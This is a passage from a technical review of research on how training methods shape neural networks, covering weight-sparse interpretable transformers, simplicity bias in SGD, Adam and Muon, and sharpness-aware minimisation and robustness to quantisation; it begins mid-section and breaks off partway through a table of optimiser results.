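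In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. On those sentences, using the first person's gender works as well as using the opposite of the second person's. The full model mostly got same-gender sentences right too, so it must have been using the first rule. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that followed the second, so pruning, like training, can produce different solutions that fit the same data.

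Drori also found nodes that had one role in the full model and a different one after pruning. He froze nodes at zero instead of at their average, which gave smaller circuits, but he suspects they are less faithful. He concludes that the pruning method is flawed and draws no conclusion about sparse training. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fall short of causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs. The factor of 16 depends on the pruning method, so it is less well supported than the bracket prediction.

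### Interpreting one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided this problem by removing one weight at a time and not choosing a task. They recorded where in a body of text the removal changed the model's predictions, and asked a language model to write a short rule, as Python code, for when the weight matters. To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied. A rule is good if this restores at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping the weight only where the rule does not apply restores at most 25%.

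The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed a test on new text. The stricter test requires a reliably good average over ten further samples.

| Model | Passed on new text | Passed stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (stories) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense (general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

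Drori's two models make the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Removing one weight from a dense model usually has a tiny effect that is hard to measure, which could explain part of the gap. However, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim find the same ranking among weights with effects of similar size. The percentages are imprecise. Before the stricter test, they varied by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the ranking did not change.

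Some rules are more specific than a description of the whole neuron would be. One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers, and its nine incoming weights have separate rules, including ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. A weight in the quotation circuit had a good rule only if the rule could refer to the preceding eight tokens, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string.

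Even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models failed the stricter test, perhaps partly because short rules about nearby tokens can't describe everything a weight might respond to.

### What readability costs

At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model more capable. Gao and colleagues could not scale sparse models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge.

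Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the rest of the chip. In training, AdamW also needs gradients for all the weights, including the zeros. Gao and colleagues expect some of this to improve, but think such models are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". They hope instead to build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and look for patterns that also occur in stronger ones.

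Sparsity is also only a stand-in for readability, since the training objective doesn't measure whether a person can understand the model. A sparser model isn't always more readable. A signal is easier to explain if it is either on or off, but Gao and colleagues found that circuits generally tolerated this simplification better when the model had more nonzero weights. Training for longer improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

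### Bridges to existing models

The other way around this drawback is to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense model, with a "bridge" before each attention layer and each layer of neurons. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. In addition to the usual loss, they penalised inaccurate translations. They also ran hybrid models, which take their first layers from one model and the rest from the other, and penalised any difference between a hybrid's predictions and the dense model's.

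The researchers tested bridges on two tasks. In the quotation task, they found the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, changed it from double to single, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the quotation with a single mark rose steeply. A similar change had a weaker effect on the other task, predicting a colon or a new line. The researchers chose the channels by hand and call these results preliminary.

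It may be possible to skip sparse training. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximated each weight matrix of the already trained GPT-2 Small as a product of two sparse matrices, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with about the same number of nonzero weights. The method used 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for sparse training, not counting GPT-2's original training data. Circuits from the two models were similar on two tasks. On two others, freezing the sparse-trained model's circuits barely reduced its performance, so they failed the test of necessity, while the decomposed model's circuits passed.

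This comparison tested only mild sparsity, since about a third of the weights stayed nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. It still suggests that someone who wants to understand an existing model should try decomposing it first.

### Algorithm or architecture?

Like an architecture, the limit on nonzero weights restricts which functions the finished model can express. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the limit as a small change to an architecture much like GPT-2's. If the researchers had chosen which weights would be zero before training, the result would be an architecture with fewer connections.

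But they didn't choose the pattern, which comes out of thousands of rounds of updating and deleting and depends on the optimiser, the data and the schedule. The method is a learning algorithm if the definition includes constraints applied during training, and its output includes part of an architecture. It is weaker evidence for the idea Pascanu and colleagues emphasise, that an optimiser can favour a property through the way it distributes updates, because the sparsity here comes from an explicit rule that would work with almost any optimiser.

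The readable circuits also depend on design choices besides that rule. Gao and colleagues limited activations, used unusually small attention heads and added a dense table of common token pairs so that the sparse weights would not have to store them. They found that some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much made the trade-off worse.

Changing only the architecture can also make neurons easier to interpret. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense and trained with ordinary AdamW, but built each layer so that only 8 of its 8,192 neurons could be active on a token. They had a language model describe what activates a neuron, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active on new text. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for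 one of the same width (guessing would give 50%). Their models were small and trained only on children's stories, and they did not measure circuits in the same way as Gao and colleagues, so it is not yet known which method gives the more readable model for the same reduction in capability.

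## Simple or rich solutions: SGD, Adam and Muon

Sparse training deliberately biases the learning algorithm towards certain solutions. The standard optimisers already have biases, and one of these biases affects which features a network learns. A feature is anything in the input that helps to predict the answer, such as the shape of an animal or the colour of the background. Networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple or dominant features first, and sometimes only those. Researchers call this simplicity bias.

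Simplicity bias can help, because a simple rule that fits the training data often works on new data. It can also hurt when the simplest feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not in other settings. If most waterbirds in the training photographs have water behind them, a network can learn to recognise water and then misclassify a duck in a field.

Adam and Muon seem to weaken simplicity bias. Researchers disagree about whether this is an improvement, partly because they use "simple" in two ways. It can describe a strong feature, which accounts for much of the connection between inputs and answers, or a rule with a simple form, such as a straight line between two classes.

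### Why gradient descent learns one feature at a time

The clearest explanation comes from deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights with nothing nonlinear between them. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by the product of its two weight matrices.

Any matrix splits into separate components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction and scales it by a factor called a singular value. The singular values of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets measure how strong each feature is in the data. If the inputs vary equally in every direction, training has to bring the network's singular values up to these strengths.

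Let s be the strength of a feature and σ the amount of it that the network has learned. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the standard result that, under gradient descent with very small steps, σ grows at the rate

2σ(s − σ)

The factor s − σ is the remaining error. The factor σ appears because each layer's gradient contains the other layer's weights, which are tiny at first. Growth therefore compounds, at a higher rate for stronger features.

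Muon removes this feedback by setting all the nonzero singular values of an update to one, so every component of a layer grows at the same speed. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) worked out that σ therefore grows as the square of time in a two-layer network until it reaches s, and then stops.

Suppose two features have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at σ = 0.0001, or 0.01 in each layer. The gradient for a layer then has singular values of about 0.04 and 0.01. Gradient descent leaves these unchanged, while Muon sets both to 1. The formulas give the following values of σ.

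| Time | Gradient descent, strong feature | Gradient descent, weak feature | Muon, strong feature | Muon, weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.98 | 0.01 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.23 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.94 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

Units of time aren't equivalent for gradient descent and Muon, so only the order of events can be compared. Gradient descent almost finishes learning the strong feature before it makes much progress on the weak one. In between, the loss plateaus near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although better solutions exist. Muon has no such plateau, which is one reason it is fast. It finishes learning the weak feature first because that feature needs to grow less.

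Adam probably doesn't learn in the one-at-a-time order either. Sign descent, which is usually studied in place of Adam, follows the same curves as Muon in a linear network with diagonal matrices.

These results assume tiny starting weights that line up with the data's components, and they describe Muon without momentum and with infinitely small steps. With steps of finite size, the gradient of a fully learned component is almost zero but rarely exactly zero, and Muon enlarges it into a full-sized step. In simulations, Dragutinović and colleagues saw singular values oscillate around their targets for this reason.

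*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) shows that no single ranking of optimisers from simple to rich works, even in linear networks. The paper also considers components that the data don't support, for which s is zero. Under gradient descent, such a component shrinks at the rate 2σ², so it shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller. Falling from 0.01 to 0.001 takes 450 units of time, 75 times as long as gradient descent took to learn most of the weak feature in the table. An idealised Muon removes the same component completely in 0.1 units. Muon therefore both learns weak features and removes false ones faster than gradient descent. Shampoo starts out like gradient descent and later catches up on weak features, but it becomes slower to remove a component that it has already learned.

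### The case for richer solutions

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that Adam learns a wider range of features than SGD. They began with three clusters of points on a plane. One class has a single cluster on the left, and the other has two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes bends around the left cluster.

A small ReLU network trained by gradient descent provably learns a straight vertical boundary and ignores the second coordinate, while sign descent learns a bent boundary. The gradient is smaller for the second coordinate, but sign descent moves both coordinates by the same amount. The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss. With ordinary training on 5,000 points, Adam also learned a bent boundary, but its accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's, because few points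 lie where the two boundaries differ.

The difference can be much larger when the simple feature is spurious. The researchers put a small coloured patch in the corner of images of handwritten digits, red on every 0 and green on every 1 and 2. The network had to separate the 0s from the rest, which it could do by colour alone. When they swapped the colours on the test images, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, so its rule was also simpler in form.

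A harder test used the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, in which each image has a digit (0 or 1) in the top half and a vehicle (car or truck) in the bottom half. The vehicle always determines the label, and the digit matches the label in 95% of training images. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of digit and vehicle, was 0.81% with SGD and 14.17% with Adam.

Guessing would give 50%, so both networks were relying mostly on the digit. But they had learned more about vehicles than these accuracies reflect. Vasudeva and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network, using data with equal numbers of examples from every group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 71.04% for SGD and 84.66% for Adam. Adam had produced more useful internal features, and it kept its advantage of about 13 points after the retraining. The balanced data raised accuracy by about 70 points, far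 more than switching from SGD to Adam did.

Adam also had better worst-group accuracy than SGD on four standard benchmarks, two with images and two with text. One is the waterbird problem, and another involves detecting toxic online comments when toxicity correlates with mentions of race, religion or gender. Yet people usually train image networks with SGD, partly because of evidence from Wilson and colleagues that it generalises better. Both findings can be true, because SGD may do better on new data of the same kind but worse when a correlation in the training data no longer holds. Vasudeva and colleagues say that simplicity bias can be useful and that they don't recommend one optimiser for everything.

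### Muon and rare groups

Vasudeva and colleagues make a similar argument about Muon on imbalanced data, where some classes or groups are much rarer than others. In a linear model of such data, each class has its own component, and more common classes have stronger components. Gradient descent therefore learns the common classes first, while Muon learns all classes at the same rate. They prove that, if the rarest class is rare enough, a simplified version of Muon has a lower loss on it than gradient descent, and that the gap grows until Muon has fitted the class.

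After that, gradient descent catches up. The loss in this model has a single minimum, so both methods end with the same weights, and the proven advantage holds only if training stops early.

The experiments mostly fit this picture. In one, each digit had its usual colour in 99% of training images. In another, the common classes of photographs had 20 times as many examples as the rare ones. In both, Muon did better on the rare cases than two optimisers that resemble SGD and Adam, especially early in training. On MNIST-CIFAR, Muon did better than SGD throughout training and better than Adam at first, but Adam eventually matched it.

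Muon's advantage over Adam was also uneven in other experiments. Models fine-tuned with Adam matched those fine-tuned with Muon at recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and beat them at judging whether one sentence follows from another. A small language model trained on children's stories learned both rare and frequent words faster with Muon than with Adam.

Other methods target rare groups directly, using training objectives designed to improve worst-group accuracy. Vasudeva and colleagues found that giving rare groups more weight in the loss had a stronger effect than using Muon. But Muon can be used without knowing which examples belong to which group.

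### The case for keeping simplicity bias

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks in which learning everything at once is harmful. They first added a bright pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a different position for each of the ten digits, so a network could classify each image by either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. To see which it used, they tested it on images without the added pixel and on images with the pixel in another digit's position.

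At the standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit alone for much longer than the network trained with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher. Both networks had learned both features by the end of training. When the digit and the pixel indicated different labels, the SGD network more often classified by the digit and the Muon network by the pixel.

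The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, and Muon did better when it was bright. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. SGD learns a faint pixel late because it is a weak feature, but learns the pixel first when it is bright enough to be the stronger feature.

One weakness of this comparison is that it uses the best accuracy each network reached at any point, because someone who didn't already have images without the spurious pixel would not know when to stop training.

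Another experiment tested whether a network learns one shared rule or many separate ones. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each kind of input had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and a given number always had to produce the same output pattern. All signals passed through one shared layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 input-output pairings.

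The network trained with SGD learned the shared rule and worked on all 49 pairings. With spectral gradient descent, the simplified form of Muon, it fitted the 14 pairings it had seen and failed on the rest. The theory predicts this because a pathway that serves many pairings receives a gradient from each of them, so under gradient descent it grows much faster than a pathway that serves only one. Under spectral gradient descent, all pathways grow at the same speed, so the shared one has no advantage. The shared layer's weights are consistent with this explanation. They had about four components after SGD, one for each number, and many more after spectral gradient descent.

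The last experiment trained a small transformer with the full version of Muon. In the cycle task, the numbers 1 to 8 stand in a circle, and each sequence moves around it by a fixed skip. With a skip of 3, for example, a sequence might run 2, 5, 8, 3, 6. The model had to predict the next number. It trained on skips of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, so it saw the forward and backward versions of 1 and 3, but only the forward version of 2. The experiment tested whether it could also predict sequences with a skip of −2.

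The model trained with SGD predicted the unseen skip almost as well as the skip of 2. The model trained with Muon learned all five training skips but failed on the unseen one. The models trained with Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen skip. The SGD model relied mainly on one attention head, while the Muon model used both about equally. This fits a theoretical result in the same paper that, in a simplified form of attention, gradient descent learns one head at a time and simplified Muon learns them all together.

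Dragutinović and colleagues report that SGD lost its advantage and also failed on the unseen skip when they used the usual classification loss instead of squared error, added layer normalisation, or added ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers. Language models normally have all three, so the cycle task is weak evidence about them. It shows that Muon can miss a shared rule that SGD finds, but gives little evidence of how often that happens. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, so going back to it is not a practical remedy.

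### Putting the order back

If gradient descent succeeds because it learns things in order, one could try to impose an order on the other optimisers. Dragutinović and colleagues did this in two ways on the cycle task.

The researchers first tried ordering the training data. They tested four orders with Muon, each introducing some skips at the start of training and others later, for example 1 and −1 first, then 3 and −3, then 2. None of the four improved the model's performance on the unseen skip. They suspect that both heads were still learning at once, so that related skips ended up in different heads.

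They then made the weights trainable in a set order. At first, training could change only part of the first attention head. The rest of that head gradually became trainable, and the second head followed once all of the first was trainable. AdamW learned the unseen skip much better with this schedule than without it. They couldn't try the schedule with Muon because Muon processes each weight matrix as a whole.

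This is a small example of what Pascanu and colleagues propose. The researchers identified a seemingly useful property of gradient descent, the gradual activation of heads, and built it into an algorithm that lacked it. However, the result depended heavily on the learning rate and comes from a single toy task.

### When a preference for strong features helps

The two sides agree about the mechanism, but their experiments differ in whether the strongest feature was the right one. SGD does badly on MNIST-CIFAR because the digit is misleading and easy to learn. It does well when the misleading feature is a faint pixel, because that feature is weak. In the task with seven kinds of input, the shared rule is the strongest feature because every pairing contributes to it. A fixed preference for simplicity helps only when the simple feature will still work later, and the training data alone may not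 show whether it will.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They kept the usual kind of optimiser and changed the activation function, the nonlinear function that each neuron applies to its input. For each task, they searched for the function that gave the best accuracy on held-out data. They measured complexity by how much a network's output goes up and down along a straight path between two examples.

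For image classification, the search found functions very close to the standard ones, which favour simple solutions, and accuracy barely improved. For tabular data, numerical prediction and some arithmetic tasks, it found functions that produced more complex solutions and did better. Even with the same images, a more complex solution worked better when the network had to output a digit's value as a number instead of choosing among ten classes.

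The optimiser may also not be the main source of simplicity bias. Teney and colleagues point to earlier work in which networks with standard activation functions favoured simple functions before any training.

Whether Adam favours rich solutions can also depend on the orientation of the data. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) rotated the three clusters from *The Rich and the Simple* by less than six degrees. The problem was just as hard after the rotation, and gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data. But Adam switched from a bent boundary to a straight one that was worse than gradient descent's.

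Sign descent illustrates why. Before the rotation, the strongest feature lies along the first axis. Afterwards, it also has a small component along the second. Sign descent moves equally along both axes, so it turns this slight tilt into a 45-degree one. That larger tilt outweighs the smaller differences between neurons that bent the boundary before the rotation.

DePavia and colleagues restored the bent boundary by changing the coordinates in which Adam trains. They sampled gradients at many settings of the weights, found the main directions in which these gradients vary, and used those directions as axes in place of the original ones. Adam's tendency to find rich solutions therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Muon shouldn't have this weakness, because rotating the inputs changes the directions of a gradient matrix's components but not its singular values.

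### Does the explanation predict new results?

Tasks chosen by other researchers give a stricter test of the account of strong and weak features. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial data, so they knew which inputs carried information and which were noise. They compared Adam, Muon and SGD with momentum, with three runs each.

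In one task, the label followed one of three rules, which applied to 60%, 30% and 10% of the examples. On the rarest rule, Muon reached 67.6% accuracy, compared with 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam, as one would expect if Muon learns rare things sooner. But Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the weights attached to the background noise frozen at their random starting values, so the noise still entered the network but training could not adapt to it. Accuracy on the rarest rule rose to 84.9% for SGD, 88.6% for Adam and 84.4% for Muon.

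Muon's 12-point lead disappeared even though the rule was as rare as before, so at least part of the lead must have depended on how the optimisers deal with noise. Some of it may also have disappeared because all three optimisers were now close to the best they could do. Even removing all the irrelevant inputs gave only 87% to 90%.

A second task contradicts the simple account more directly. The label was the majority vote of 17 weak signals, and one stronger cue matched the label about 90% of the time in training but only half the time in testing. If Muon gave weak features a more equal share of the learning, it should have relied on the cue least, but it relied on the cue most. When the cue was wrong, accuracy was 38.3% with Adam, 35.7% with SGD and 24.7% with Muon. All three reached about 80% overall when trained without the cue, so the weak signals were learnable.

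One possible reason is that the theory is about components of a matrix, which need not match the features a person would name. With only two classes, the correlations between inputs and labels form a single component, which contains the cue and all 17 votes. At least in a linear model, learning every component at the same speed can't separate the cue from the votes.

Richer solutions also did not make complicated rules easier to learn. Zhang and Liu tested parity, where the label depends on whether the number of negative signals is even or odd. Parity has no simple part to learn first, because any incomplete set of the signals gives no information about the label. All three optimisers learned parity with up to eight signals. With ten, SGD reached 84.8%, Adam 78.1% and Muon 75.0%. With 13 or more, all three performed at chance. Muon's result could improve with better tuning, since it did best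 at the lowest learning rate the researchers tried.

In Zhang and Liu's hardest task, half of the examples needed a complicated rule, and more than 3,000 of the inputs were noise. They tried 20 optimisers and variants, and every one stayed at about 50% on those examples, no better than guessing. Freezing the weights attached to the noise raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for the three main optimisers. Removing the noise only at test time, after normal training, had no effect. Like the schedule that helped AdamW on the cycle task, freezing changes the learning algorithm but not the optimiser's formula. Here it made far more difference than the choice of optimiser, but Zhang and Liu had to know in advance which inputs were noise.

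## Robustness to changes in the weights: seeking flat minima

A network's weights often change after training, because engineers round them to save memory or fine-tune the network on new data. Small changes like these do little damage if training has reached a flat minimum, a solution around which the loss rises slowly, rather than a sharp minimum, around which it rises steeply.

Researchers first looked for flat minima hoping to improve performance on new data, rather than robustness to changes in the weights. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that a model at a flat minimum doesn't need precise weights, so it takes less information to describe and is less likely to have memorised the training examples. The claim that flat minima do better on new data is much more controversial than the claim that they are robust to changes in the weights, which is almost true by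 definition.

### How sharpness-aware minimisation works

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced the best-known method for finding flat minima, usually called SAM. Ordinary training minimises the loss L at the current weights w. SAM minimises the highest loss within a distance ρ of them:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), over all changes ε of length at most ρ

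Finding the worst nearby point exactly would be too slow, so SAM estimates it from the gradient. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights.
2. Move a distance ρ uphill, to w + ρg/‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length.
3. Compute a second gradient at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary optimiser step using the second gradient.

Computing two gradients per update nearly doubles the cost of training.

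Suppose a loss with a single weight w equals 50w² up to w = 0.1 and ½(w − 1.1)² beyond it. This loss has a sharp minimum at 0 and a flat one at 1.1. Both minima have zero loss, but changing the weight by up to 0.2 can raise the loss to 2 from the sharp minimum and only to 0.02 from the flat one.

Suppose the weight is w = −0.02, the step size is 0.015 and ρ = 0.2. The gradient is −2, so gradient descent moves to 0.01 and soon settles at 0. SAM first moves uphill to −0.22, where the gradient is −22. It then uses this gradient to update the original weight, which moves to −0.02 + 0.015 × 22 = 0.31, in the flat valley. Later steps take it close to 1.1.

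SAM leaves the sharp valley because its second gradient is large even when w is almost at the bottom. But from w = 0.05, the same rule gets stuck near w = 0.2, which isn't a minimum. It gets stuck because the uphill move from there lands at the bottom of the sharp valley, where the gradient is zero.

### What SAM improved

Foret and colleagues tested SAM mainly on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SAM cut one network's error from 16.1% to 12.8%. On ImageNet, the large classifier ResNet-152 had an error of 19.2% after 100 epochs with SAM, compared with 20.3% after 200 epochs of ordinary training, which takes about as much computation.

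SAM's largest gains came when training labels were wrong. When the researchers randomised 80% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 26.2% with SGD and 77.9% with SAM. Mixup, an existing method that trains on blends of two images, reached 70.2%.

SAM also flattened the loss, as its designers intended. In one network, the curvature in the steepest direction was about 24 after ordinary training and 1.0 after SAM. Pascanu and colleagues cite SAM as an example of an optimiser built to improve the solution rather than speed up training.

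But some results in the original paper suggest that flatness doesn't fully explain why SAM works. SAM worked better when it searched for the worst nearby point separately for small groups of examples, although the theory behind it concerns the whole training set. When Foret and colleagues used a more exact gradient of SAM's objective, the results got worse.

### The same network can be flat or sharp

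A more basic objection, which predates SAM, is that one can make a minimum sharper without changing what the network computes. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

For example, suppose a network outputs w₂ × max(0, w₁x) and is trained on the input 1 with the target 1. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. With the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², the total curvature at a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues prove that, for networks with one hidden layer, rescaling the weights in this way can raise the curvature in the most curved direction without limit, while the outputs stay the same. So curvature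 alone can't determine how well a network generalises.

One reply is to measure changes relative to each weight's size, which gives adaptive sharpness. Raising both weights by 1% raises the output by about 2% in either version of the example, so rescaling no longer affects the measure. Another reply is that Dinh and colleagues show only that some sharp solutions generalise well, so all flat ones might still do so. Ordinary sharpness also still matters if the weights will change by a fixed amount. For example, adding 0.1 to w₂ raises the output by 10% in the first version and doubles it in the second.

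### Does flatness predict accuracy on new data?

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts accuracy. Among 56 image transformers trained on ImageNet with different settings, the correlation between adaptive sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, so flatter models sometimes did worse.

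They also studied 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images. Other researchers had fine-tuned most of these versions on ImageNet. The flatter versions consistently did worse on drawings, sketches and other unusual images. The learning rate probably explains this. High learning rates lead to flatter solutions, but they also overwrite more of the general features that CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

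Across 50 versions of the language model BERT that differed only in random seed, the correlation between sharpness and error was at most 0.04, even on a test where error rates ranged from 45% to 95%.

A simple model in the same paper suggests why no single measure works. The model is linear, but each weight is the product of two trained numbers. With a suitable scaling, average sharpness over random changes equals the L1 norm of the weights, and sharpness in the worst direction equals the L∞ norm. The first is a good guide when the true solution is sparse, and the second when it is spread evenly over many weights, so choosing a measure means making an assumption about the data.

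These comparisons are between finished models, so they don't contradict the finding that SAM improves accuracy, but they do cast doubt on the usual explanation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) examined that explanation in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, using a task where they could work out which solutions are flattest. Each input had 30 entries of 1 or −1, and the label was the product of the first two. They trained small ReLU networks on 100 examples.

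| Network | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| With bias terms | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias term is a constant added to a neuron's input, and the two kinds of normalisation rescale the neurons' activations. In the network with bias terms, one of the flattest solutions memorises the data. It has one neuron for each training example, active only on that example, and outputs zero for any other input. SAM found a flatter solution in this network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution did much worse on new inputs.

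With layer normalisation, SAM found a solution that generalises, even though an equally flat memorising solution exists. Something other than flatness must explain this, and Wen and colleagues don't know what. SAM achieved low sharpness in both networks, but only one of them generalised. Anyone designing an algorithm to produce a property therefore has to test for the intended benefit directly, because a low value of the quantity the algorithm minimises doesn't guarantee it.

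### Adam reduces a different kind of sharpness

Ordinary optimisers can also drift towards flatter solutions. Once a network fits its training data, random noise in the gradients keeps its weights moving among solutions that fit about equally well. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, prove that when the training labels contain fresh random noise at each step, this drift leads SGD to minimise the sum of the curvatures along the individual weights, and Adam to minimise the sum of the square roots of those curvatures.

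The difference matters in the linear model whose weights are products, θ = uv. With suitably scaled data, the curvature along u is proportional to v², and along v to u². SGD therefore minimises u² + v², which is at least 2|θ|, while Adam minimises |u| + |v|, which is at least 2√|θ|.

The absolute values add up to 1 in both the solutions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so SGD is not biased toward either. The square roots add up to 1 in the first and 1.41 in the second, so Adam is biased toward the first, which is sparse. In experiments on this kind of model, Adam recovered a sparse solution from fewer examples than SGD needed.

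Elsewhere, Adam tends to spread weight evenly, as in the linear classifier with 100 features. The opposite result here depends on the product form, the label noise and training for a very long time after the model fits the data. Li and colleagues also found no advantage for Adam in deep matrix factorisation, where the goal is a matrix with few nonzero singular values. They think Adam's measure of sharpness doesn't favour such matrices.

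### SAM in language models

*Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* (2025) reports that standard SAM is ineffective for language modelling. A language model gives each possible next token a score (a logit) and converts the scores to probabilities. SAM reduced sharpness largely by manipulating these scores, not by making the model's function simpler. Two modified versions of SAM that address this problem improved language models of several sizes. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe a related problem in classifiers. Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its scores lowers its sharpness without changing any of its decisions.

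In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) returned to the more modest aim of a model that withstands later changes. One of their tests was quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so each weight moves to the nearest one.

The experiments used language models with 20 to 150 million weights. Before rounding, models trained with SAM were no better than those trained with AdamW, and sometimes slightly worse, but rounding the weights harmed them less. For a model with 60 million weights trained on 24 billion tokens, rounding to four bits raised the loss by 0.14 with AdamW and 0.08 with SAM. With much longer training, the increase was two to three times smaller with SAM than with AdamW. Random noise in the weights also harmed SAM's models less, and they forgot less after most kinds of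 fine-tuning.

The researchers avoided most of the extra compute by using SAM only for the last 10% of training, while the learning rate falls. This kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the training compute. They then took OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, and trained it on another 50 billion tokens with either AdamW or SAM. The SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 43.2 for the AdamW version, but lost 40% less of its performance when its weights were rounded to four bits.

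A higher learning rate had a similar effect without extra computation. Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the step size. In the one-weight example, that limit is 2/0.015, or about 133, so gradient descent can stay in the sharp valley, where the curvature is 100. With a step size of 0.03, the limit would be about 67, so gradient descent couldn't stay there. Watts and colleagues found that a peak learning rate ten times the one that gave the best ordinary performance still reduced the damage from rounding, though it made the unrounded model worse.

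Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) also emphasise the learning rate in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*. They studied open models with up to 32 billion weights and found that rounding the weights does more harm once the learning rate starts to fall, largely regardless of how much data the model has seen.

Watts and colleagues measured lower curvature in the directions in which fine-tuning moved the weights. They didn't measure curvature in the directions in which rounding moved them, so it is less certain that flatness explains the rounding result.

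### Which optimisers tolerate rounding?

*Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025; presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026) compared six optimisers on language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion weights. Three of them have not appeared above. SOAP runs an Adam-like update in rotated coordinates, PSGD learns a preconditioner that reflects curvature, and Scion, like Muon, controls the size of updates to whole matrices.

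The researchers trained all models of the same size to the same loss, then rounded the weights and activations to four bits. The table gives the average accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks after rounding. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Optimiser | 350M | 500M | 760M | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 53.93 | 55.65 | 59.26 | 63.88 |
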